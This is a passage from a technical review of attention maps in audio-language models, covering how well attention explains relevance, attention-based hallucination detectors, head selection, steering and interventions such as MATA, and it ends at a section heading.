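Attention matches the importance of the encoder's vectors better than the importance of the original sound, in some cases much better. Mixing inside the encoder therefore explains part of the mismatch, as Jain and Wallace suspected for their text models. But a considerable mismatch remains even for the encoder's vectors, which cross-attention reads directly.

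Papi and colleagues conclude that cross-attention accounts for only 49 to 63 percent of the relevance of the input, and at best for 52 to 75 percent of the relevance of the encoder's output. However, these percentages are correlations, not shares of the relevance. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation that two measures have in common, which is 24 to 40 percent for the input and 27 to 57 percent for the encoder's output. The "half" in the paper's title is therefore best read as "moderate agreement".

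Averaging heads helped here. In the English recogniser, individual heads had correlations between −.02 and .52, while the average over all heads and layers reached .58. But averaging all the heads was harmful for word times. One possible reason is that a word has one location, but the sounds that help a model recognise it may extend into neighbouring words, and different heads may attend to different parts of those sounds. The two experiments also used different models and measures, so the contrast is only suggestive.

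They also tested the maps by removing the time steps that each map ranked highest, 5 percent at a time, and measuring how quickly the transcript deteriorated, on a scale up to 100. Attention scored 41.2, saliency reduced to time steps scored 52.9, and the full saliency map, with its separate frequencies, scored 91.3. Most of the gap between attention and the full map comes from losing the frequencies, which no map over time steps can show. It is fairer to compare attention with saliency reduced to time steps, and attention is worse in that comparison, but not drastically. Without a score for random deletion, it is hard to say how much better than chance either is.

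Losing frequency information matters more for sound scenes than for a single speaker. If a dog barks while a radio plays, both sounds fall in the same time steps, so a large attention weight on those steps could relate to either sound.

SPES is an imperfect reference because blanked patches are unnatural input, and Papi and colleagues acknowledge that it has some error. Its saliency maps took about 27 hours of computing for the smallest model and six to eight days for the largest, while a decoding run that also produces the attention maps takes a few minutes. This speed makes attention attractive as a rough guide, at least for transcription and translation. The study did not test question answering or models that insert audio tokens into a language model.

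### Attended positions and supporting content

In a transcript, a word is usually right if it matches the speech at the attended moment. A description of a sound scene leaves more room for error, because a model can attend to a real sound and misidentify it. An attention map shows the attended position, where the weights are largest, but not whether that position contains supporting content, meaning a sound that would justify the words.

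In the 495 descriptions by Audio Flamingo 3 discussed earlier, Sun and colleagues found that real and invented sounds drew similar total attention in layers 15 to 22, but that the attention could peak at different moments. In their main example, attention for "water flows" and for the invented "goat baas" peaked at different points in the clip. They show this with individual maps and don't measure overlap across all the clips, so their evidence shows that the peaks can differ but not how often they do.

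To find out what the attended vectors contain, they compared them with text:

1. They passed sound captions through the language model and stored the internal vectors of the words.
2. For each sound that the model named, they took the three most attended audio positions in each of the eight layers, which gives 24 vectors.
3. They found the stored vectors that pointed in the most similar direction to each of the 24 and retrieved their captions.
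4. A position cast one vote for the named sound if any of its captions mentioned a matching sound. In the main test of Audio Flamingo 3, a sound with fewer than five votes counted as invented.

The retrieval picks up information about the recording. In a separate check on eight evenly spaced tokens per clip, at least one of the five closest captions matched the clip's label 64.4 percent of the time. The rate fell to 3.0 percent for silence and 5.5 percent with shuffled labels. But the labels describe whole clips, so the check doesn't show that a token carries information about the sound in its own 40 milliseconds.

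Votes separated real sounds from invented ones much better than the amount of attention did. The next table covers 500 clips per model from AudioSet Strong, a collection with labelled sounds. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which average a detector's precision over all levels of recall. A random detector would score about the same as the proportion of invented sounds.

| Model | Invented sounds | Attention score | Uncertainty of the output | Supporting content |
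|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 38.7% | .47 | .58 | .79 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 31.1% | .44 | .40 | .61 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 23.8% | .35 | .41 | .50 |

The attention score is better than chance for all three models, so the amount of attention has some value as a warning. The score is a single number, whereas some researchers feed many attention features to trained classifiers. It had the highest precision of any method for Audio Flamingo 3 on DCASE2019, a set of household recordings for which only 16 of the model's 500 descriptions contained an invented sound. Six of the seven descriptions flagged by the attention score contained one, compared with eight of the eleven flagged by supporting content. With so few cases, one more or one fewer error would change the comparison considerably.

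The scores may overstate the advantage of supporting content because, according to the paper's appendix, the researchers selected the groups of test clips after inspecting outcomes. The scores also depend on what counts as a match. For Audio Flamingo 3, accepting only the exact sound label, and no broader or narrower category, lowers the score from .79 to .59, which is still above attention's .47.

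It is also unclear how much the attended positions contribute to the method. Evenly spaced tokens matched the clip's label in nearly two thirds of cases, so votes from tokens chosen without attention might separate real from invented sounds almost as well. Testing the method with evenly spaced or random positions would settle this. If those positions worked equally well, the result would show that the audio tokens contain evidence about which sounds are present, but not that attention points to that evidence.

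### Silencing the attended sound

Deleting the sound at the attended positions gives more direct evidence about them. In the goat example from Sun and colleagues, silencing the ten most attended positions removed the mistaken goat from the description, but also the water, which was really in the recording. The new description mentioned only a crowd of people talking loudly. Attention for different sounds may overlap, and the water may be flowing during the same moments that the model mistook for a goat. The attended stretch can therefore support one part of a description but not another.

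That case is not typical. The researchers repeated the procedure on 500 clips per model, silencing ten positions for every sound that the voting method judged invented. They compared this with silencing random positions and with a protected version that spares the ten most attended positions of every sound judged real. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of named sounds that were invented, and the second is the percentage of labelled sounds that the description covered.

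| Model | Original audio | Random positions | Attended positions | Attended, with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22.7 / 31.8 | 26.7 / 31.6 | 16.8 / 33.5 | 14.9 / 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 30.5 / 35.5 | 38.7 / 32.1 | 23.4 / 36.7 | 21.4 / 38.6 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 19.7 / 30.5 | 35.2 / 23.6 | 19.4 / 27.8 | 19.4 / 27.8 |

Silencing the attended positions lowered the proportion of invented sounds in two models and left it almost unchanged in the third. Silencing random positions raised that proportion in all three, presumably because the gaps themselves cause errors. When the attended positions were silenced, coverage of real sounds rose slightly in two models and fell in one, so the method can remove a real sound along with the invented one, but usually doesn't.

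This is good evidence that attention finds stretches of sound that matter to what the model writes, even when it writes something false. A user who saw the peak for "goat" and concluded that the clip contained a goat would be wrong, although the first three steps of the inference may all have held. (Moving attention towards other parts of the recording is a different intervention, since it leaves the sound in place.)

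### Peaks that most questions share

A peak at second 12 looks like the result of a search for the answer. Much of the pattern, however, seems to be settled before the model reads the question. Park and colleagues predicted how much attention each audio token would receive from the encoder's output alone, using

$$s_i = w \cdot e_i + b,$$

where $e_i$ is the vector that the language model receives for audio token $i$. They fitted $w$ and $b$ once for each model, on recordings without any labels. The formula ranks tokens by how far their vectors extend in one particular direction.

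On eleven of thirteen models, the predicted ranking had a correlation of at least .69 with the ranking by actual attention. The exceptions were Qwen-Audio-Chat, at .29, and Qwen2-Audio, at .57. For Qwen2-Audio, which appears in much of the research on attention maps, a small neural network in place of the formula reached about .94, so its attention is also predictable, but not linearly. The formula still reached .78 on Voxtral and .71 on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni when refitted to the deepest quarter of the layers, so it does not merely reproduce the first layer's attention.

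The attention in these tests comes from the audio positions, so a later question could not have affected it. Results for attention from positions that the question can affect are more informative. The overlap of .71 reported earlier for different questions about one passage (against .14 for random sets) means that two questions share about 83 percent of their top tokens, or about 156 of the 188 most attended in a recording of 750 audio tokens. When Park and colleagues gave a neural network the question as well as the encoder's output, it predicted this attention no better than without the question (.62 with it, .66 without).

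It is only partly clear what the tokens with the highest predicted attention have in common. In recordings of talks, 1.8 percent of them were silent, compared with 15.4 percent of random tokens. In audiobooks, words such as "the" and "of" made up 14.4 percent of them, compared with 29.1 percent of random tokens. But loudness, position, word boundaries and similar properties explain little of the prediction's success. After the researchers controlled for eleven of these properties, the formula's correlation with attention was still 95 to 97 percent as strong.

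The earlier deletion test on Voxtral showed that these tokens matter more than equally loud ones. Removing the top tenth also raised the word error rate by 51 percentage points more than removing random tokens did, and by 42 points more than removing tokens from similar positions in the clip. The same kind of deletion hurt Phi-4-Multimodal's transcripts and weakened Qwen2.5-Omni's preference for the correct option in multiple-choice questions. The tokens matter because a model needs them for almost any task. If a station announcement says that the train to Leeds leaves at 9:40 from platform 6, the names and numbers would attract attention whether the user asks for the time, the platform or the destination, and deleting them would damage all three answers. A map with peaks on "Leeds", "9:40" and "6" would look like a sensible explanation for the answer "platform 6", even though nearly the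 same map would accompany the answer "9:40".

The remaining differences between maps may be informative. When Park and colleagues shortened recordings for multiple-choice questions, they corrected the predicted ranking with early attention from the tokens after the audio, including the question. The correction improved accuracy in eleven of twelve comparisons and did not change it in the other. On one test of spoken dialogue, Qwen3-Omni-30B's accuracy rose from 87.7 to 94.3 percent with the same number of tokens. To learn what a map shows about one question, a researcher could therefore ask several questions about the same recording and subtract the average map from the map for that question. A peak that remains after the subtraction is better evidence of a response to the question than one that appears for every question.

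Attention after the question is not always the better guide, though. On Phi-4-Multimodal, Park and colleagues fitted the same formula to attention from the last rows of the prompt, which is closer to what most published maps show. Deleting the tokens it ranked highest left word error 2.8 to 6.7 percentage points lower than deleting those it ranked lowest. The task may explain this, because the last rows produce only the first word of a transcript, and later words depend on other parts of the recording. The formula also predicted this attention less accurately, with a correlation of .59. On Qwen2.5-Omni, choosing tokens by either kind of attention gave similar accuracy on spoken dialogues.

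The overlap of .71 comes from one model and from comprehension questions about 50 spoken passages. The maps might overlap less if one question were about a speaker's mood and another about the words spoken, or if the questions were about separate sounds in a street scene. The measure also combines many heads, so it could hide a few that locate the sound relevant to each question while the rest attend to the same prominent tokens every time. Whisper has a similar split, in which a few of its 384 heads follow the words and most do not.

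## Attention as a predictor of errors

If a few heads do follow the relevant sound, their attention might help predict which answers are wrong. Such a signal would be useful even if nobody knew why it worked. For example, a company that transcribes phone calls could use it to choose which transcripts a person should check. The signal has to work on recordings that weren't used to develop it, and preferably on new kinds of recordings and tasks. An explanation has to meet a different standard because it is a claim about how the model reached its output.

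In an experiment on text models, a signal that predicted errors well did not help to correct them. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier on the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-3B to predict whether its solution to a maths problem was wrong. On 200 new problems the classifier reached an AUROC of .95. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher error score than a random right one, so guessing would score .5. They then shifted the vectors of this model and a larger one away from the direction that the classifier associated with errors. Accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 percentage points. This doesn't prove that the signal has no effect, since the intervention may have been too crude.

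### A listening score from 20 heads

Glazer and colleagues select their 20 heads in Qwen2-Audio with a set of calibration questions. For each question $x$, they record the audio share $a_{\ell h}(x)$ at the last position of the prompt, and $y(x)$, which is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The score of a head is the correlation between the two:

$$\rho_{\ell h} = \mathrm{corr}\big(a_{\ell h}(x),\ y(x)\big)$$

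They keep the 20 heads with the largest correlations of either sign and combine them into one number per question, which they treat as an indicator of listening:

$$A(x) = \frac{\sum \rho_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(x)}{\sum |\rho_{\ell h}|}$$

Picking the best 20 of 1,024 heads would produce impressive correlations even if attention had nothing to do with correctness. With 200 calibration questions, about 20 heads would have correlations stronger than .16, positive or negative, by chance. Glazer and colleagues therefore test the score on separate questions. They report that it predicts correct answers on these and does much better than scores from random heads, but they don't give a figure for its accuracy. The score was also higher for questions where a silence run changed the chosen option than for questions where it didn't (p < .001).

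The silence check is the better evidence that the score is related to audio use, but it would be stronger if it controlled for correctness. Changed answers may be correct more often than unchanged ones, in which case any score that tracks correctness would be higher for them. Comparing the two groups among correct answers alone would rule out this explanation.

### Listening or easy questions

A head's attention can correlate with correctness because some questions are easier than others. In this experiment, Qwen2-Audio correctly answered 42 percent of the speech questions and 55 percent of the questions about environmental sounds. A head that always attends more to environmental sounds than to speech would therefore show this correlation, even if its attention were unrelated to correctness within each group. Long answer options could have a similar effect, since they lower the audio share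 and may also make a question harder.

*Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (Grace and Wang, 2026) measured how uncertain four models were about the first token of their answer. On MMAU, this uncertainty predicted errors with an average AUROC of .821 with the recording and .728 without it. Much of the information needed to predict errors therefore seems to be in the question and its options alone.

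Grace and Wang also measured how much the model's output probabilities shifted when silence replaced the recording. For Qwen2-Audio on MMAU, the size of the shift predicted errors with an AUROC of only .578, compared with .804 for the probability of the most likely first token. The shift measure ignores whether the recording pushed the model towards the right answer, so a better measure of audio use might predict errors more accurately. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a score that predicts correctness also measures listening. The .804 is also a baseline for the listening score, because the model computes that probability anyway, but Glazer and colleagues compare their score only with random heads.

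Researchers can control for difficulty by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. Yuan and colleagues generated five solutions to each of 50 maths problems. For the 18 problems where Qwen2.5-3B produced both right and wrong solutions, the average error score was .28 for the right ones and .48 for the wrong ones, so difficulty alone could not explain their result. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, early in a model's reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across questions once difficulty was taken into account, but still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

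A similar test is possible for audio. Grace and Wang repeated each question with the correct option in every position. The recording and the difficulty of the question hardly differ between these versions, so if the model gets only some of them right, a listening score that still separates the right answers from the wrong ones would be much more convincing.

### Negative correlations and steering

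Heads with negative correlations cause a different problem. Such a head attends less to the recording when the answer is right, so when it attends more, the "listening" score falls. Suppose the score used two heads, with correlations of .3 and −.2. If they give the audio 40 and 10 percent of their attention, the score is (.3 × .4 − .2 × .1)/.5 = .20. If the second head then raises its attention to the audio to 30 percent, the score falls to .12. Glazer and colleagues don't say how many of the 20 heads have negative correlations.

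Correlation also doesn't depend on the overall level of attention. A head whose audio share varies between 1 and 2 percent could rank above one that gives the audio 90 percent of its attention on every question. The paper calls the selected heads "audio specialists", but the selection doesn't require them to attend much to audio.

Glazer and colleagues also use the heads to steer the model, and this raises accuracy on MMAU from 49.20 to 57.25 percent. They run each question once with the recording and once with silence, and save the internal vectors at the last prompt position after each layer, $h_\ell^{\text{aud}}$ and $h_\ell^{\text{sil}}$. They then add a weighted sum of the differences to the final vector:

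$$h^* = h_{\text{final}}^{\text{aud}} + \beta \sum_{\ell} w_\ell\,\big(h_\ell^{\text{aud}} - h_\ell^{\text{sil}}\big)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength and $w_\ell$ is the proportion of the 20 heads that lie in layer $\ell$. The heads therefore determine only which nine layers contribute and by how much. The differences contain everything the recording changed at that position, including content from other heads and content that arrived through the question tokens. The intervention doesn't change any attention weights, so the gain can't show that the selected heads' attention to audio causes correct answers.

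Another version of the experiment comes closer to the heads themselves, because it adds only the differences in their own outputs:

| Added to Qwen2-Audio's internal vectors | Accuracy on MMAU |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.20% |
| Output differences of random heads | 49.42% |
| Difference from the best single layer | 53.82% |
| Output differences of the selected heads | 54.30% |
| Differences from the selected heads' layers | 57.25% |

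The gain of 5.1 points for the selected heads, compared with 0.2 for random ones, is good evidence that the selected heads carry useful content about the recording. But a head's output can change because its attention weights change or because the value vectors do, and the experiment does not distinguish between these causes.

The random control for the best method is looser. Steering with the layers of 20 random heads raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Such heads would fall in about 15 layers on average, many of them early, whereas the selected heads lie in layers 14 to 26. The selected heads' advantage may therefore come partly from their depth. A single random set can also be unreliable. In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) steered the model Ultravox towards one of six speakers using five random sets of 29 heads with the same distribution over layers, and success rates ranged from 0.8 to 65.0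 percent. Glazer and colleagues' random sets of 10, 20 and 30 heads gave similar gains of 2.2 to 3.1 points, which is somewhat reassuring.

The gain from steering also depends on the baseline. Grace and Wang measured 65.8 percent for Qwen2-Audio without steering on the 1,000-question version of MMAU. The two groups prompted the model and scored its answers differently, so some of the gain may make up for a weakness in one setup.

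### Detecting invented speech

Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, set out to build a detector rather than to measure listening. They look for fluent text with no basis in the recording, in transcripts and translations by Qwen2-Audio and the 3-billion-parameter Voxtral. For every head and every generated token, they compute four features:

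- The audio ratio is the head's attention to the audio divided by its attention to the audio and the previously generated text together.
- Audio consistency is the correlation between the head's weights on the audio tokens at this step and at the previous step.
- Audio entropy is $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, where $p_j$ are the weights on the audio tokens, rescaled to sum to one. It is high when attention is spread widely over the recording.
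- Text entropy is the same quantity for the text tokens of the input.

A head that follows speech attends to a new moment for each word, so its audio consistency should be low. In one example from Voxtral, a head's attention moved steadily along the recording while the model produced a correct transcript, but stayed near the beginning while it produced an invented one. The attention did not shift to the text, so a measure of total attention to audio might have missed the problem.

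After averaging over the output, there are four numbers per head, or 4,096 for Qwen2-Audio and 3,840 for Voxtral. A logistic regression turns these numbers, $x_k$, into a probability:

$$P(\text{hallucination}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_k c_k x_k)}}$$

Training chooses the coefficients $c_k$ and the constant $b$ to fit labelled examples. The researchers trained on 40,000 recordings of European Parliament speeches in English, German, French and Spanish. They labelled a transcript as a hallucination if the sum of its word error rate and a score for differences in meaning exceeded 0.7. Among 1,950 transcripts they checked by hand, 97.9 percent of those labelled as hallucinations were real ones, but the label covered only 44.3 percent of all hallucinations. The detector therefore learns mainly to find severe cases, and the tests use the same kind of label.

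For translation, they trained new detectors and labelled the 5 percent of outputs with the worst automatic quality scores as hallucinations. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), where chance is again the proportion of hallucinations.

| Test | Model | Best of entropy and perplexity | Audio ratio only | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament speeches | Qwen2-Audio | .49 | .56 | .58 |
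| Parliament speeches | Voxtral | .44 | .67 | .69 |
| Phone calls | Qwen2-Audio | .69 | .60 | .61 |
| Phone calls | Voxtral | .59 | .58 | .55 |
| Translation, new detector | Qwen2-Audio | .25 | .39 | .43 |
| Translation, new detector | Voxtral | .17 | .38 | .43 |

Entropy and perplexity measure how uncertain the model is about the words it writes. On speeches like those in the training data, the audio ratio outperformed them by .23 for Voxtral, the gain Waldendorf and colleagues emphasise. The gains in translation were also large. A single untrained attention score, like the baseline in Sun and colleagues' tests, reached only .04 and .09 on the speeches, where chance is about .03. The useful information seems to lie in how particular heads behave, and a trained classifier can find it.

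This success does less to explain why the hallucinations occur. Like the audio share, the audio ratio falls as the output grows, so a low average may partly reflect a long output. In one of the paper's examples, Voxtral adds a final clause about deaths and financial losses that isn't in the reference transcript. A detector can use length to find hallucinations, but a low audio ratio that reflects length wouldn't prove that the model had stopped using the recording.

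Internal vectors other than attention can also predict errors. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) trained a hallucination detector on the internal vectors of Whisper's decoder. The detector worked slightly better on a layer's final output than on the output of its cross-attention or self-attention.

### About 100 features, and where transfer fails

Most heads add little. Voxtral's results on the speeches levelled off at about 100 heads per feature, while five heads did no better than perplexity. In another test, the researchers repeated the training on five overlapping parts of the data with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, and kept only the combinations of a head and a feature whose coefficients were nonzero in at least four of the five runs. Of the 99 that remained, 39 were audio ratios and 36 were audio consistencies. For Voxtral, using only these lowered PR-AUC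 on the speeches from .69 to .66 but raised it on phone calls from .55 to .64, probably because the classifier trained on the full set had learned details specific to parliamentary recordings.

Qwen2-Audio's detector transferred badly to phone calls. With all features, it flagged 76 percent of the transcripts, although only about 21 percent were hallucinations, so roughly three out of four flags were false alarms. The detector's ranking of transcripts must have become worse, as well as its threshold. Waldendorf and colleagues mainly blame the threshold because PR-AUC was about the same as on the speeches. But chance-level PR-AUC rose from about .03 to .21, so a detector that separated good and bad transcripts equally well in both settings would have scored much higher on the phone calls. The PR-AUC for perplexity did rise, from .49 to .69.

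Detectors trained on transcription failed almost completely when applied to translation. Their PR-AUC was .15 for Qwen2-Audio and .08 for Voxtral, where chance is .05, and they flagged more than 80 percent of the outputs. The definition of a hallucination also changed between the tasks, which may account for part of the failure. For each feature, the 50 most important heads for transcription and the 50 for translation overlapped by 8 to 32 percent. Two random sets would overlap by about 5 percent, so the tasks share some informative heads, especially for audio consistency. The true overlap may be larger, because a regression can select either of two heads that carry nearly the same information.

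### Choosing heads by their effect

A head can be useful to a detector without affecting the output at all. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AHAMask*, select heads in a different way, by training a switch for each one:

$$\text{attention output of layer } \ell = \sum_h m_{\ell h}\, o_{\ell h}, \qquad m_{\ell h} \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $o_{\ell h}$ is what head $h$ would normally add to the residual stream. All the other parameters stay fixed. The model receives a recording without any instruction, and training adjusts the switches until it performs one particular task, such as naming the speaker's gender. The results for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Audio include:

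| Condition | Word error in transcription | Gender correct | Emotion correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, all heads on | 3.65% | 91.0% | 64.5% |
| No instruction, all heads on | 218% | 0% | 0.2% |
| No instruction, trained switches | 2.99% | 94.4% | 71.0% |
| No instruction, same number of random heads on | 165% | 0% | 0% |
| No instruction, switches trained on the base model | 157% | 0% | 10.2% |

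(Word error can exceed 100 percent when a model adds words.) The trained and random sets differ so much that another random draw would be unlikely to change the conclusion. Selecting heads by their effect therefore provides evidence that correlation can't, because switching this particular set of heads on and the rest off changes what the model does.

This evidence applies to the set as a whole. All the heads start switched on, and 653 of the 1,024 remain on for transcription, so many may stay only because they do no harm. Large sets also overlap by chance. The sets for transcription and translation share .60 of their combined heads, compared with about .51 for random sets of the same sizes. For transcription and speaker verification, the figure is .38, slightly below the .40 expected by chance.

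The switches also don't test audio use. They replace an instruction, and a head that makes the model answer "male" or "female" instead of writing a transcript might carry no information about the voice. Turning off a head also removes all the information it moves, from text as well as audio. To test whether Glazer and colleagues' 20 heads matter for listening, researchers could block only those heads' attention to the audio, then compare the change in the answer's score with the change from doing the same to several random sets of heads in the same layers.

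Such a test is worthwhile because two attention-based methods can select very different heads. Das ranked heads once by how much attention they gave to the speaker in question, and once by the share of their attention to all speakers that went to that speaker. The two lists of 100 heads had 69 in common in Qwen2-Audio, 37 in SALMONN and only 4 in Ultravox.

### When a user can rely on a detector

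An attention-based detector is a reasonable tool for sorting outputs if someone has tested it on the same model, task and kind of recording. On 10,000 parliamentary recordings, Voxtral's detector with all features would flag about 320 transcripts, of which about 210 would carry the hallucination label, and it would miss about 130 other labelled transcripts. This is useful for deciding what to check first, but unflagged transcripts may still contain hallucinations, particularly as the label covers fewer than half of all hallucinations.

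The detector also has to add information beyond signals that take less compute. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tested this for hidden states in two text models by combining them with information from the output. Adding hidden states raised AUROC by only .002 to .004 on a task where they were a strong predictor alone, but by .03 to .06 on multiple-choice questions, where they were weaker alone. Waldendorf and colleagues compare attention with entropy and perplexity but leave combining them to future work. On phone calls, someone using Qwen2-Audio would do better with perplexity alone.

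A new task requires new labelled data and usually new training. Moving from clean speeches to noisy calls requires at least a new test and a new threshold. The same caution applies to a change in the prompt, which can alter the audio share. It also applies to a model update, even if the architecture stays the same, because the switches in *AHAMask* failed when Guo and colleagues moved them between two versions of Qwen2-Audio.

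A new test needs many recordings because severe hallucinations are rare. A sample of 1,000 parliamentary recordings would contain only about 30 severe hallucinations. If the detector caught 62 percent of them, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points.

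## What changing the attention shows

An error detector only reads attention weights, but researchers can also change them. Some report that models answer more accurately when they give the audio more attention, and it is tempting to conclude that too little attention caused the errors. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The change raised attention to the audio, and this rise, not a side effect, improved the answers.
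2. The improvement would also appear on new questions.
3. The additional correct answers depend on the recording.
4. Low attention was the original fault, and the change did not merely compensate for a different one.

To support the first premise, researchers have to measure the share of attention on the audio after the change and compare it with the share after a random change of the same size. To support the second, they have to choose their settings on questions separate from the test questions. To support the third, they have to run the model with the altered attention and silence in place of the audio.

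The fourth premise is the hardest to support, because a remedy that works doesn't identify the fault. Turning up a radio helps a listener with poor hearing, even if the broadcast was not too quiet. Glazer and colleagues raised accuracy by steering internal states, without changing any attention weights. Sun and colleagues reduced invented sounds in three models, though only slightly in one of them, by silencing the moments that received the most attention for those sounds. If a successful remedy identified the fault, this result would imply that those models had been attending to the audio too much.

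A low share of attention may not be a fault. In image-language models, *Process then Retrieve* (2026) replaced image tokens with the text tokens closest to them in meaning, and attention to those positions rose. The paper infers that image tokens receive less attention because they need less further processing. The replacement may have changed other things too, so this is only one possible explanation.

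### Adding to the scores and multiplying them

The interventions change the scores that enter the softmax, so the weights in each row still sum to one. If $z_j$ is the score of audio token $j$ in one row, a researcher can replace it with one of the following:

$$z_j + c, \qquad z_j + \alpha\,|z_j|, \qquad \alpha z_j$$

Adding the same constant $c$ to every audio score changes the audio share but not how attention is divided among the audio tokens. The second formula is the "upweighting" used in *A Closer Look at Failure Modes in Temporal Understanding* (Kulkarni, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), which adapted it partly from work on image models in *Paying More Attention to Images* (Liu, Zheng and Chen, 2024). Upweighting never lowers a score. The third formula, "scaling", sharpens attention within the audio if $\alpha$ is above 1 and flattens it if $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.

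Take a row with one text token followed by two audio tokens, and suppose the scores are either 2, 1 and 0 or 0, −1 and −2. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so both rows give the same weights of .67, .24 and .09. The changes nevertheless affect them differently:

| Change to the audio scores | Audio share, scores 2, 1, 0 | First audio token's part of that share | Audio share, scores 0, −1, −2 | First audio token's part of that share |
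|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .33 | 73% | .33 | 73% |
| Add 1 | .58 | 73% | .58 | 73% |
| Upweight, α = .5 | .43 | 82% | .49 | 62% |
| Scale, α = 2 | .53 | 88% | .13 | 88% |
| Scale, α = .2 | .23 | 55% | .60 | 55% |

Doubling the scores sharpens attention equally in both rows, but it raises the audio share in one and lowers it in the other. Nobody could predict this from an attention map, because the two original maps are identical. Upweighting raises the audio share in both rows, but it also sharpens attention when the scores are positive and flattens it when they are negative. Each method therefore changes both the amount of attention and its distribution.

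To change only the distribution, a researcher could keep the audio share $s$ fixed and reshape the weights $A_j$ within it:

$$\tilde{A}_j = s\,\frac{A_j^{\alpha}}{\sum_{k \in \text{audio}} A_k^{\alpha}}$$

Together with the added constant, this would allow a clean comparison of the two effects.

### MATA and the middle layers

The method in *Pay More Attention To Audio*, which Wang and colleagues call MATA, needs no training. It alters only the attention of the last token in the sequence, which produces the next word, and multiplies that token's scores for all audio tokens by 1.1 in layers 10 to 20. The results were:

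| Model | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy with MATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | MMAU | 59.4% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | MMAU | 71.1% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | MMAR | 56.6% | 61.2% |
| Ke-Omni-R-7B, a further trained Qwen2.5-Omni | MMAR | 64.1% | 66.8% |

Wang and colleagues compared layers and strengths for Qwen2.5-Omni on the same 1,000 MMAU questions they used to report its gain, so part of that gain may come from choosing the best setting. The MMAR results are better evidence because they come from other questions. The exact strength also made little difference, since multiplying by 1.05 gave 72.7 percent on MMAU and multiplying by 1.15 gave 73.2 percent. The improvement therefore seems likely to hold on similar new questions.

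It is less clear that MATA raises attention to the audio, despite its name. It uses the scaling formula with $\alpha$ = 1.1, which lowers negative scores. The paper reports audio attention only before the change.

Increasing attention to audio helped in some layers but not in others. Applying the same change to layers 0 to 10 reduced accuracy on MMAU to 0.9 percent, far below chance, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers. Applying it to layers 20 to 28 hardly helped (71.4 percent). Wang and colleagues argue that early changes distort the initial encoding of the context, while late ones come after audio and text have combined.

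MATA's evaluation also doesn't test the model with silence in place of the recording. In *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show why such a test matters. They measured how much additional training raised models' scores when the models were tested with the recording and with silence of equal length. For Qwen2-Audio on MMAU, their most effective method raised the score by 14.8 points with the recording and 11.2 points with silence. Training with silence in place of every recording still raised the model's score on real recordings by 7.6 points.

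MATA does not train the model, so it cannot teach the model to guess better from the questions. But it might change how often the model answers in the required form. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen2-Audio gave an answer outside the listed options on 17.2 percent of MMAU questions before training and 7.6 percent afterwards. Their baseline accuracy was only 45.2 percent, so such answers were probably rarer in MATA's setup, but a few points of improvement could still come from better formatting. Running MATA on silent recordings would show how much of its gain depends on the sound.

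### Which sound came first

Kulkarni and colleagues compare upweighting with scaling. They wrote 1,657 four-option questions about everyday recordings with known event times. The questions ask which sound starts earliest, ends latest or lasts longest, and the correct sound differs from the others by at least a second. Given silence instead of the recordings, four models scored between 20.6 and 32.5 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so answering the questions requires information about the recording.

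Qwen2-Audio, one of the four models, may not have received the audio. Its accuracy with the recording matches its accuracy with silence to two decimals on all three types of question, and adding the recording to a written caption left its scores unchanged. Qwen2-Audio clearly responds to recordings on other tests, so a fault in the setup seems likely. Kulkarni and colleagues ran their interventions only on Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, so such a fault would not affect those results.

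A map from the last prompt token showed more attention to text than to audio in most layers. If this imbalance were the main problem, raising attention to audio should be the best remedy. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this on questions the models had answered incorrectly, and report the fix rate, the percentage of these errors that an intervention corrects. In all heads and layers, they changed attention from the last prompt token, from keywords such as "earliest", or from both.

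Changing both worked best. Scaling then had an average fix rate of 20.5 percent in Audio Flamingo 3, compared with 15.8 percent for upweighting. In DeSTA2.5-Audio the figures were 20.1 and 10.1 percent. (Averaging the paper's results by task gives slightly lower figures for upweighting, which appear in the table below.)

| Change, from keywords and last prompt token | Audio Flamingo 3 | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
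|---|---|---|
| Upweight, α = .5 | 15.4% | 9.4% |
| Scale, α = 2 (sharper) | 20.5% | 9.7% |
| Scale, α = .2 (flatter) | 13.1% | 20.1% |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that an imbalance between audio and text alone cannot explain the failures, and that how attention is distributed within the audio also matters. They don't claim to have found the complete cause, and mention weak encoder representations as another possibility.

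A result from image models supports the same conclusion. In *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest*, Gong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) increased LLaVA-1.5's attention to the image. The F1 score on questions about which objects were present rose steadily with the size of the increase, by 3.11 points in total. On questions about how objects relate to one another, only mild increases helped, and stronger ones returned the score to about its original level. Working out which of two sounds came first also involves a relation, so it may need more than increased attention to the recording.

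### How many errors a disturbance would correct

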